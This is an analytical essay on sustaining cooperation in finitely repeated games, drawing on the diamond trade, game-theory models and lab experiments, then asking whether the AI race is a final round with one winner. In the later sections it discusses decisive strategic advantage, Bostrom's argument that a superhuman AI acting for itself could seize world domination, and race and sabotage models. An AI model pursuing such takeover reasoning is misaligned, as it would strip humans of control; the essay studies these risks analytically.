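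Lawsuits are an awkward sample for measuring how much the fear of dismissal adds to managers' temptation to lie. Shareholders sue after a share price collapses, when managers tend to fear for their jobs. Frightened managers would therefore be common in court even if secure managers lied just as often without being sued. Researchers would also need to count the managers of failing companies who told the truth.

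The manager also differs from a trader in the tenth round, who takes what he can because the end is certain. The manager often lies in the hope that business will pick up before anyone notices and he will keep his job. The old punishment has lost its force for both, but the manager is also trying to prevent the end, and this motive gets stronger the more he stands to lose.

### The diamond trade

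Every dealer eventually retires or dies, so backward induction implies that no dealer is safe to trade with. Diamond dealers solved this problem for a long time. They sell stones on credit, and diamonds are so small, valuable and hard to trace that courts can do little about a buyer who disappears with them. *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, by the legal scholar Barak Richman, argues that Jewish dealers in New York could trust one another partly because of their families. A newcomer generally needed an inherited good name to enter the trade, which helped to "resolve an end-game problem". Richman (2006) writes that an old dealer stayed honest through his last transaction so that his children might inherit valuable livelihoods.

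The religious community also helped, since many of the cutters and brokers were ultra-Orthodox Jews who valued belonging to it as much as money. The economist Lee Benham, reviewing Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* for the Independent Institute, retells Richman's conversation in New York's diamond district with a fairly poor man who was holding millions of dollars' worth of stones. When Richman asked why he didn't take them and leave, the man replied, "Where would I go?"

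A family can keep up a reputation after one member dies, but only if its trade is still worth inheriting. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that diamond merchants had come to trust each other less in recent years and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

There is a decent case for blaming shorter horizons. Nearly a decade earlier, Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty and Globalisation* had listed three pressures that might unravel the old system. Low-wage workers in India were displacing Western merchants. Consumers wanted political oversight of a secretive business. De Beers, which had controlled 80 to 90% of world diamond production for most of the twentieth century, according to a summary of *Stateless Commerce* (2017), had begun to skip the middlemen and sell directly to consumers. The Indian competition and De Beers's new strategy gave New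 York dealers reason to doubt that their children would have a business to inherit.

Profits had fallen too. NDTV's *Uncertain Future for Global Diamond Trade as Profits Vanish* gives consultants' estimates that the firms that cut and polish diamonds would share about $100 million in profit in 2015, down from $900 million in 2010. If a family firm earns 90 a year and discounts the future as the parts maker did, its future is worth 810, and it won't run off with stones worth 500. If its profit falls as far as the cutters' did, to 10 a year, its future is worth only 90, and it is tempted to take the stones, even if it expects to stay in business just as long. Thin margins and short horizons both make a reputation less valuable, so we can't tell from a wave of cheating alone which was responsible.

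India is a problem for the horizon explanation. Benham reports that Jain families from one small Indian town now handle perhaps 80% of the world's diamonds, with marriage ties and religious rules much like those of the Orthodox dealers. Their trade was growing, yet JCK's *Apocalypse Now?*, a report in a jewellery trade magazine, describes a chain of defaults in India, including a reported $100 million insolvency at one company. Some of these firms may have been unable to pay rather than cheating. Squeezed margins explain their troubles better than any expectation that the trade would soon end.

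The loss of confidence in arbitration may be the more important cause. Reputation works only if someone trusted by everyone announces who broke his word. Otherwise an honest dealer can't easily prove his honesty, and even one who expects his grandchildren to sell diamonds gains less from being honest. JCK also reported that Israel's diamond exchange was bringing in a retired judge to restore trust in its rulings, and quoted a lawyer who credited New York's Diamond Dealers Club with restoring the credibility of its tribunal. If better arbitrators can win back trust, the dealers cannot all have given up on the future.

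But the two causes reinforce each other. Richman notes in *Stateless Commerce* that arbitration's penalties matter only to merchants who hope to stay in business for the long term. The tribunal therefore can't discipline dealers who plan to leave, and Benham thinks a tiny percentage of defectors is enough to unravel the whole system. Shorter horizons probably did some of the damage in New York, but Richman's evidence doesn't show how much.

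## The case that cooperation survives large stakes and known endings

The diamond trade is a poor test of the end-game view because horizons and profits shrank together. In a laboratory, an experimenter can announce the last round in advance and keep the payoffs the same. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried this on a small scale in 1950, and their two players cooperated much of the time. Most players in later experiments have cooperated until near the end, although backward induction implies that they should defect from the start. Theorists have proposed several explanations, which differ on when cooperation should fail.

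### A small doubt about the other player

The backward induction proof requires each player to be sure that the other is selfish and logical. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the economists Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game in which one player has a small doubt about this.

Suppose Ruth and Carl will play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, and both know the number. Ruth is selfish and logical. Carl thinks she probably is, but he thinks there is a small chance that she always plays tit-for-tat.

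1. If Ruth defects when Carl has just cooperated, she gives herself away, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Both then know that she is selfish, so they defect for the rest of the game.
2. If she copies tit-for-tat, Carl can't tell which kind of player he is facing.
3. Carl can cooperate until she first defects. If she really plays tit-for-tat, he earns the cooperative payoff until the end. If she doesn't, she cheats him once and he stops. With many rounds left, he should take the gamble.
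4. Ruth can foresee this, so she gains by pretending until the end is near.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. The limit depends on the payoffs and the size of Carl's doubt, but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in almost every round.

We can work out how long Ruth keeps pretending by rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets a and the cooperator gets b. The payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0) give a = 2 and b = −0.5. Let q be the probability Carl assigns to Ruth being a tit-for-tat player, and n the number of rounds left. If Ruth defects now, she gets at most a, and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she gets at least b now, and Kreps and colleagues showed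 that she can expect at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a from the later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better if n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q. If q is 10%, this threshold is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Ruth will imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 938.

The formula guarantees nothing for a game of ten rounds, but its inventors pointed out that it is very conservative. A rougher calculation suits short games better. Suppose each player is either a defector, who always defects, or a retaliator, who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Over ten rounds, two retaliators get 30 points each and two defectors get 10 each. If a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator gets 9 and the defector gets 14. A player who thinks the other is a retaliator with probability p does better as a retaliator if 30p + 9(1 − p) is more than 14p + 10(1 − p), which holds when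 p is above 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is low because a player loses only 1 point by trusting a defector but 16 by failing to trust a retaliator.

Even if Carl knows that Ruth is selfish, she will keep imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, as long as she isn't certain that he knows. He will pretend to be fooled because he benefits too.

But the kind of doubt matters. In a second version of the model, each player suspects that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner, even in a single round. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but not if only one player has this doubt. Even when both have it, they will defect from the start if each expects the other to.

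The theory is also much less reassuring about the last round than about the earlier ones, because a selfish Ruth still defects at the end. In the model, every round is equally valuable, and with these payoffs her reputation is worth about one round of cooperation for each round still to come. If a single round offered a prize much bigger than that, she would give up her reputation to win it.

### Something left to punish with

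Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round breaks down because that round has only one equilibrium, so the players have no worse outcome to threaten each other with. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, the economists Benoit and Krishna (1985) studied games whose last round has more than one equilibrium.

Suppose Ruth and Carl can also fight, which hurts both of them. This table shows one player's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

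| | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| **You fight** | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If both players defect, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both fight, since a player who alone stops fighting gets −3 instead of −2. The last round therefore has two equilibria, one that gives each player 1 and one that gives each −2.

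Ruth and Carl can agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and to fight until the end if either cheats earlier. A player who cheats in round nine gains 2 but then gets −2 instead of 1 in round ten, so he loses 1 overall. Cheating earlier is worse because the fight lasts longer. If both keep the agreement, each finishes with 28, compared with 10 if both defect throughout. The agreement works even though both know when the game will end, and even if each is sure the other is selfish.

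Benoit and Krishna proved a general result of this kind. In a long enough game, players can sustain average payoffs close to any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what he could guarantee himself. The result requires only weak conditions, but the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet them.

The difficulty is that Ruth and Carl might not carry out the punishment. Suppose Carl cheats in round nine. Both would then rather forget it and take 1 each than fight and lose 2 each. If they can talk, they will probably agree to forget it, and if Carl expects that, he has no reason to behave in round nine. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993), the same economists studied equilibria that survive such talks. They found that as the game gets longer, the average payoffs from these equilibria either shrink to a single point or lie along the frontier where nobody can gain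 without somebody else losing. A punishment is more likely to survive if the victim gains from it, since she then has no reason to forgive, but in mutual ruin the victim loses too.

### Uncertain dates and people with principles

Backward induction also requires both players to know when the end will come, to know that the other knows, and so on without limit. The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from this common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible. Suppose Ruth and Carl both know that round ten is the last, but Ruth isn't sure that Carl knows. If he doesn't, he may cooperate in round ten as long as she hasn't cheated him, which gives her a reason to cooperate in round nine. Telser's point about a latest possible date therefore holds only if the date is common knowledge.

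Roy Radner suggested in 1986 that players may settle for a payoff close to the best they could get. If two players cooperate for all ten rounds, each gets 30. One who cheats in the last round gets 32, which is only 7% more. If neither cares about 7%, neither cheats in the last round, and neither has a reason to cheat earlier in anticipation. This explanation depends on the last round being no bigger than the others. If it were a hundred times bigger, cheating would add 200 to a payoff of 327, which few people would ignore.

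Guilt can hold some people to their word even in a final round, and this also makes the reputation theory more plausible. Carl's doubt about Ruth is reasonable only if some people are committed to reciprocating, and a few such people may give many selfish players a reason to imitate them.

It is hard to tell from ordinary life how many such people there are, but experimenters can count them in the laboratory by watching what players do when they know the game is about to end.

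### Known endings in the laboratory

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms and met a new anonymous opponent in each game. In each round, two players who both chose a high price earned 60 pfennigs each, and two who both chose a low price earned 10 each. If they chose differently, the low-price player earned 145 and the other lost 50. The students also wrote down their reasons, which helped the researchers estimate when a player had planned to defect in games where his opponent defected first.

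Hardly any pairs cooperated steadily in the first few games. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once one player defected, both defected until the end. With practice, players planned to defect earlier. The average planned round of defection was 9.2 in game 13 and 7.4 in game 25. The researchers counted a player who never meant to defect as round 11. The change varied a good deal between the six groups of students. By the last game, one group's average had fallen to 5.5, while another's was still 9.0.

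Selten and Stoecker thought these results counted against the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which rational players cooperate and then defect near the end in their first game. The students learned to cooperate first, and only later learned to defect at the end. Selten and Stoecker also doubted that players simply valued cooperation for its own sake, since those who defected near the end evidently cared more about the money. But three students never planned to defect in the later games, and wrote that this was a matter of principle.

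The experiment did not settle whether cooperation would eventually disappear. Selten and Stoecker built a model in which a player whose opponent defects first, or at the same time, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defects first may wait one round longer next time, in case he defected too soon. In a small group, the model implies that cooperation eventually dies out, possibly very slowly. In a very large population, cooperation can stabilize, with defection confined to the last few rounds, if players are more willing to delay defection than to move it earlier.

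Other experimenters found the opposite, that cooperation lasted longer as players gained experience. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation theory directly and thought it predicted behaviour well. In their ten-round games, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, convincingly explained the disagreement. They reanalysed five earlier experiments, with 340 players, and ran a new one with over 200 students at New York University. Beginners often defect, return to cooperation and defect again. With practice, most settle on a simpler plan: they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect for good. Players who learn this plan stop defecting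 by mistake in the early rounds, which makes the average first defection come later. But among pairs who cooperated in the first round, the first defection came earlier as they gained experience. In the new experiment's most cooperative game, which had eight rounds, the most common round for a first defection, excluding round one, came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

The students played either four or eight rounds per game, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or hard. In both versions, two cooperators got 51 points each per round and two defectors got 39. A player who defected against a cooperator got 63 in the easy version and left the cooperator with 22, compared with 87 and 5 in the hard version. Embrey and colleagues compared a retaliator with a defector, as in the ten-round calculation above, to find how sure a player must be that the other is a retaliator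 before cooperating is worthwhile. The table shows this threshold, calculated from their formula, beside what the students did.

| Game | How sure a player must be | Cooperated in first round, games 1–15 | Cooperated in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
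| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

The two games with a threshold of 41% produced similar first-round cooperation, even though one was twice as long as the other. People seem to cooperate more in long games mainly because cooperation is worth more there, and the difficulty of reasoning back through many rounds seems to matter little.

Experienced students cooperated in the last round only 3 or 4% of the time, whichever version they played. Practice and generous payoffs preserved cooperation early in the game but had almost no effect at the end. Embrey and colleagues simulated how their players would behave over 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80%, though it was slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

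Players also seem able to predict each other's behaviour. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other player to do. The answers were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games without one.

The longest experiment gives the most hopeful results. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues recruited 113 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 94 completed the study. Participants played twenty ten-round games a day on twenty weekdays in August 2015, with a random anonymous partner for each game. In each round, two cooperators got 5 points each and two defectors got 3 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 and the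 cooperator got 1.

On the first day, more than 80% of players cooperated in the first round. For about a week, they defected earlier and earlier, as in the student experiments. After the seventh day, Mao and colleagues found no significant day-to-day change in when players first defected. Thirty-six of the 94 players showed no sign of unravelling. From day seven onwards, these players cooperated for as long as their partner did, even in the tenth round, in at least 80% of their games. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey afterwards, 38 people said they had deliberately refused to defect first.

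Mao and colleagues concluded from a learning model that a large enough minority of such people can stop the unravelling permanently. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation fell faster, but the effect was limited. The payoffs may explain some of the difference. By Embrey and colleagues' formula, Mao's players needed to be only 11% sure that the other was a retaliator, a lower threshold than in any of the four New York games. Mao's players may also have guessed that they would meet the same people again after the tenth round.

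Acting on principle also cost the players little. They earned an average of $4.47 a day for 200 rounds, so cheating a cooperative partner in the tenth round was worth about one cent.

### Cooperation for thousands of dollars

In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, where players stood to win far more. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked and then each secretly chose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The pots averaged more than $20,000, so a contestant who stole an average pot from someone who split gained about $10,000 more than by splitting. The two might never meet again, yet a little over half the contestants chose to split.

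This is much more cooperation than Embrey and colleagues found in their final rounds, for a prize about a million times larger than the cent at stake in Mao's experiment. Cooperating is easier here than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, though, because if the other contestant steals, you get nothing whether you split or steal. Contestants also chose in front of friends, family, employers and a national audience, often after promising to split, so for anybody who cared what those viewers thought, this was not really a final round.

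Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that most people would take seriously but that looked tiny beside the others in the show. Van den Assem and colleagues called this the "big peanuts" phenomenon. Contestants seem to have judged a pot against what they might have been playing for. This fits the earlier arithmetic of unusually large disputes and suggests that people will find it hardest to cooperate when a prize is far larger than any they have seen.

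The contestants also behaved less like retaliators than the reputation theory would suggest. They were less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, but van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that they split more often when they had reason to expect the other contestant to split. Young men cooperated less than young women, and the difference reversed among older contestants.

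Some of the same researchers studied a second show, in which three contestants bargained over a large sum that they had to divide into unequal shares. In *Standing united or falling divided?*, van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues reported that contestants who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, were less likely to give way, and took home more. Contestants who announced that they would not back down did well relative to the others, but they didn't win more money in absolute terms, and they harmed the rest. Ideas of fairness evidently still influence people when the sums are large. But everyone had to agree in this game, so nobody could win by breaking his word at the last moment.

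Larger sums also make people less willing to punish. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, reports an experiment in poor villages in north-east India. One person proposed how to divide a sum and another accepted or refused, with both getting nothing after a refusal. People often refuse insulting offers when the sums are small, but hardly anyone refused when the sum was 20,000 rupees, most of a year's wages. Refusing means giving up money, and retaliation often requires a sacrifice too, so the result suggests that victims will accept an insult when they would lose enough by resisting it.

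### From players to companies and states

The student who earned the most in the New York experiment took home $34.70, and Mao's players averaged about $107 for a month's work. Even a pot of $20,000 is tiny beside the revenue of a large company, let alone the power of a state. We therefore can't tell from laboratory experiments whether the 40% of players who refused to cheat for a cent would refuse for a fortune. *Golden Balls* is some evidence that many people would still refuse for a few thousand dollars when playing in public.

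The players also had little to lose, since a contestant who chose to split and whose opponent stole went home no poorer than he came. In a struggle for dominance, a player might lose something he already has, which would give him a reason to defect out of fear as well as greed. The older experiments suggest that this matters, since players cooperated less in the first round when they stood to lose more from being cheated.

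Participants in a contest that happens only once also can't practice. In the three older experiments with ten-round games, 36% to 61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, compared with 67% to 93% in the first round of their last game. Rival companies or governments in a new kind of race are like the beginners, many of whom had not yet learned that cooperation would benefit them. Beginners also rarely cooperated at the end, with only 14% to 22% doing so in the tenth round.

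An executive or a minister also acts for other people. He might feel less guilt about cheating on behalf of shareholders or citizens than about cheating for himself, or his colleagues might refuse to go along. Experiments with individual students are weak evidence about which is more likely.

The laboratory experiments, however, leave out much of what makes informal order work. The players were anonymous, so someone who cheated met the next partner with a clean record. A company or a government has a name, and others will remember what it did. It may therefore behave better than a student in an experiment, as long as it expects those who remember to be able to act on it.

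## The case that the AI race is a final round with one winner

A company or state that won the AI race outright might not care about being known for breaking promises, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state that could destroy its rivals doesn't have one if they could destroy it in return. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Decisive strategic advantage*, the holder may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Bostrom thought that an AI far more capable than people in almost every field might gain such an advantage. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

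### Four premises

The argument that the race is a final round comes down to four premises.

1. AI that speeds up AI research can turn a small lead into a large one.
2. The leader can then stop its rivals from catching up.
3. Nobody can punish the leader afterwards for the promises it broke on the way.
4. The competitors know this while they are still racing.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. Its rival gets the same speed-up six months later, but by then the leader has made five years' progress at the old rate. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) expects something similar once a developer has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, because AGI would outperform human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic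 advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could also have this result. If everybody's research runs ten times faster, a one-year lead is worth ten years at the old pace.

A large lead ends the contest only if the leader uses it against the others, perhaps by disabling their data centres or threatening them with weapons they can't match. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that much of what holds people back from using such a lead would not restrain an AI. For example, people are wary of betting everything they have on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. His point applies to an AI acting for itself. It is less useful for predicting what a company or government would do if it controlled its AI and still had ordinary human fears, though rivals would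 be unwise to count on those fears.

The winner could also break its promises more safely than anyone in the earlier cases, because by definition nobody can do much harm to the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. The diamond trade could shut out the children of an old dealer who ran off with the stones, and a rancher who cheated one neighbour would still have to live among the others.

The competitors also have to believe all this before the race is over. Whether they are right matters less at that stage, because a developer that wrongly expects a final round will cheat as readily as one that is right, and a rival that sees this coming may cheat first. A little doubt can help sustain cooperation, as it did in Neyman's model, because a developer that isn't sure its rival sees the race this way has a reason to keep cooperating for a while.

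### Running out of time and knocking out the others

The ten-round games ended on schedule whatever the players did. The last round had no larger stakes than the others, and both players kept their earnings. The AI race would end differently if one competitor removed everyone who could retaliate.

The winner would then have a lot of influence over when the end came. Telser requires that there always be some chance of another round, but that chance restrains people only while they think they might face one after cheating. A developer about to take a decisive lead can be fairly sure that it won't face one. The stakes are also highest at that moment, whereas the last delivery under a grain contract is no bigger than any other.

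The losers would lose more than one round's income. A developer that falls behind is like the manager who lies about profits because he expects to be fired. It may cheat to avoid being eliminated, even if it would have willingly kept its word in a race that nobody could win.

In one respect, though, this ending is less hopeless than that of a game with a fixed number of rounds, which no agreement can extend. The rivals could in principle prevent anybody from winning for as long as they all held back.

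### Trouble before the end

The prospect of somebody winning can weaken cooperation even if rivals don't know when it will happen. Let h be the chance, in each round, that one of them wins for good. If a player would give the next round a weight of d in a game that nobody can win, they should now give it only d(1 − h), because the next round may not happen. With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperation requires d(1 − h) to be at least 0.5.

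At d = 0.95, cooperation can last if h is 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.76, but not if h is 0.5, which gives 0.475. The cutoff is an h of about 0.47. If the players use tit-for-tat, which needs a weight of two-thirds, the cutoff falls to about 0.30.

Long before that, a smaller h reduces the size of the dispute that cooperation can survive.

| Chance that somebody wins for good in a round (h) | Weight of the next round | Largest dispute cooperation can survive |
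|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19 times normal |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 9 times normal |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 6 times normal |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 3 times normal |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.3 times normal |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | Cooperation fails even at normal stakes |

These numbers depend heavily on the length of a round, meaning how long cheating can go on before anybody notices and responds. Suppose h is 0.5 a year, but rivals can catch and punish cheating within a month. The chance that somebody wins in any one month is then about 5.6%, and the weight of the next month is about 0.94, so cooperation can last even though there is an even chance that the race will end within a year.

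Expecting h to rise can have the opposite effect. Suppose two developers see only a 5% chance of a winner this year, but both expect it to reach 50% in five years and plan to defect from then on. In the year before, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect then too, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier year, back to the present. In practice they would probably cooperate for longer, as the laboratory players did, but the pressure to defect would begin while the chance of a winner was still small.

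So far the calculation has counted the end of the game as worth nothing to either side, but one side wins a prize. At h = 0.2, a player who cheats gains 2 now and loses about 6.3 in later rounds, which leaves him about 4.3 worse off. Suppose cheating also shifts five percentage points of the chance of winning from his rival to him. Cheating is then worthwhile if the difference in value between winning and losing is more than about 87. The prize doesn't have to be enormous for that, since cooperating forever in a game that nobody could win would be worth 60. It doesn't matter whether the difference comes from how good it is to win or how bad it is to lose.

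### Cutting corners on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of an AI race with a single winner.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
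3. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the version where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams start at safety level s. If one team cuts its own level by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the chance that its AI causes a disaster rises by x. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1.

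The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity greatly affects the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the top team's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. At e = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up could win by taking less. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, so in this model a final round is most dangerous when it is close.

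Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the race is a final round. In their model, the teams play once, the first AI settles everything and nobody can be punished later. The model describes how badly such a race could go, but it is not evidence that the real race has these features. They did not conclude that the teams were doomed, and suggested building trust, merging projects and agreeing to take more care than the equilibrium implies. However, they did not explain what would make the teams keep such an agreement.

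### Sabotage between the United States and China

Governments can interfere with each other's research as well as speed up their own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

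Root then adds to the model, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the last version he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. Those risks could give the two countries a reason to cooperate in stopping the technology from spreading.

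The result for repeated play seems odd, because repetition allows ranchers and cartels to cooperate. An AI race may differ because each round affects where the sides start the next. A country that holds back its AI programme may start the next round behind, whereas a rancher who behaves well this year doesn't start next year with fewer cows. If so, future rounds give each side a reason to seek an advantage now. They might still support cooperation if both sides expected to start each round level.

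Root treats sabotage as what happens when cooperation fails, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope the threat of it will restrain every state. They describe a system of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which they compare to nuclear deterrence. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its projects before it succeeded. On the assumptions above, punishment after the final round is impossible, so they move it to just before. The threat depends on rivals noticing the bid in time and being able to stop it.

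### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025, revised May 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared risk of disaster may not make everybody more careful. The paper models two states that can each deploy AGI before it is safe.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100 for a successful AGI, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that it works safely. If it doesn't, each state loses 200, whoever caused the disaster.

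- A state that deploys first expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60.
- A state whose rival deploys first expects −0.5 × 200 = −100.

Each state therefore prefers to go first, although it expects to lose 60. If the disaster cost 400 instead of 200, the two figures would become −160 and −200, and going first would still be better by 40. Both states bear the cost of disaster in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

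With these numbers, racing beats being second whenever the prize is above 20, but deploying is worthwhile in its own right only when the prize is above 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 400, the region runs from 20 to 420, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states race at an expected loss. By the same reasoning, a serious accident that frightened everybody would not slow the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

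Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that decides not to strike first expects to survive. It therefore compares the payoff from a first strike with roughly zero, not −100. With the same numbers, it would strike only for a prize above 220, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold. Fear of retaliation restrains both sides in a standoff, but Tan assumes that after a successful AGI deployment the loser would have nothing to retaliate with.

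The pressure to go first grows if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, though at most one of them can be right. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 60%, and its rival's with a probability of only 40%. If a disaster means a loss of 200, deploying its own AGI seems to reduce its expected loss by 0.2 × 200 = 40 compared with a deployment by its rival. That is more than the cost of 10, so the state would go first even if the prize were worthless. Here the size of the disaster does affect the decision, but the states that fear it most have the most reason to hurry.

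The argument's weakness is that each state compares only going first with letting its rival go first. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is far better than −60, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. The harm from a disaster cancels out of the comparison only because Tan assumes that one state's restraint has no effect on the other's behaviour. People who disagree about informal order disagree about whether restraint by one side brings restraint by the other.

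Tan defends the assumption in a reply to Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their basic model, two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to speed up, and exactly one of them will get AGI. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk, both are likely to speed up. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan argues that the countries in their model are deciding whether to start a race, while those in his are already racing and can each assume the other will continue. That may be a fair description of the United States and China, but it is a judgement that his equations don't establish.

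The models also differ on what the loser gets. Abraham and colleagues assume the second country gets some benefit from using the technology once the first has developed it. Tan assumes it gets almost nothing, which makes racing more attractive. With his formulas and the numbers above, racing for a prize of 100 stops being attractive if the loser gets 40% of it. If the two countries share the prize equally, neither ever has a reason to go first.

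Tan also leaves it to later research to estimate the value of waiting. In his model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety work. If it rose to 39% after five years, it would reach 63% after ten, so both states would gain if both waited. His argument that waiting is worth almost nothing depends on the rival refusing to wait.

### Who wants a sovereign

If nobody can punish the winner later and fear of disaster doesn't restrain anyone either, the obvious conclusion is Hobbes's, that only a power strong enough to make every competitor keep its agreements could hold them back.

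Few people who model the race put it so bluntly. Tan comes closest. He thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He then supposes that "a regulatory authority" could make any developer post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. He doesn't explain who could impose this on the United States and China, and any body able to do so would be very like Hobbes's sovereign. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same idea of a suicide region and concludes that "we cannot rely on trust" and must restructure the game itself, also without saying who could do so.

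The race might also produce a sovereign without anyone agreeing to it. Hobbes accepted that a sovereign could come to power by conquest as well as by agreement, and Bostrom's singleton would be a sovereign by conquest. The losers would presumably have preferred to choose their sovereign beforehand, which is an argument for agreeing on one, though there are serious objections to giving anybody that much power.

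One can accept that the winner would have a decisive advantage without accepting this conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They conclude that racing would be self-defeating and that states should cooperate to control the technology. They describe the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

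## The case that the AI race is not a final round

If Katzke and Futerman are right, a race can have a last round and a single winner without giving anybody a reason to defect. Other researchers question whether the AI race has a last round. They point out that nobody knows when the race will end, that the team in front may not win, and that a lead may not last long enough to be decisive.

### A prize that isn't worth the risk

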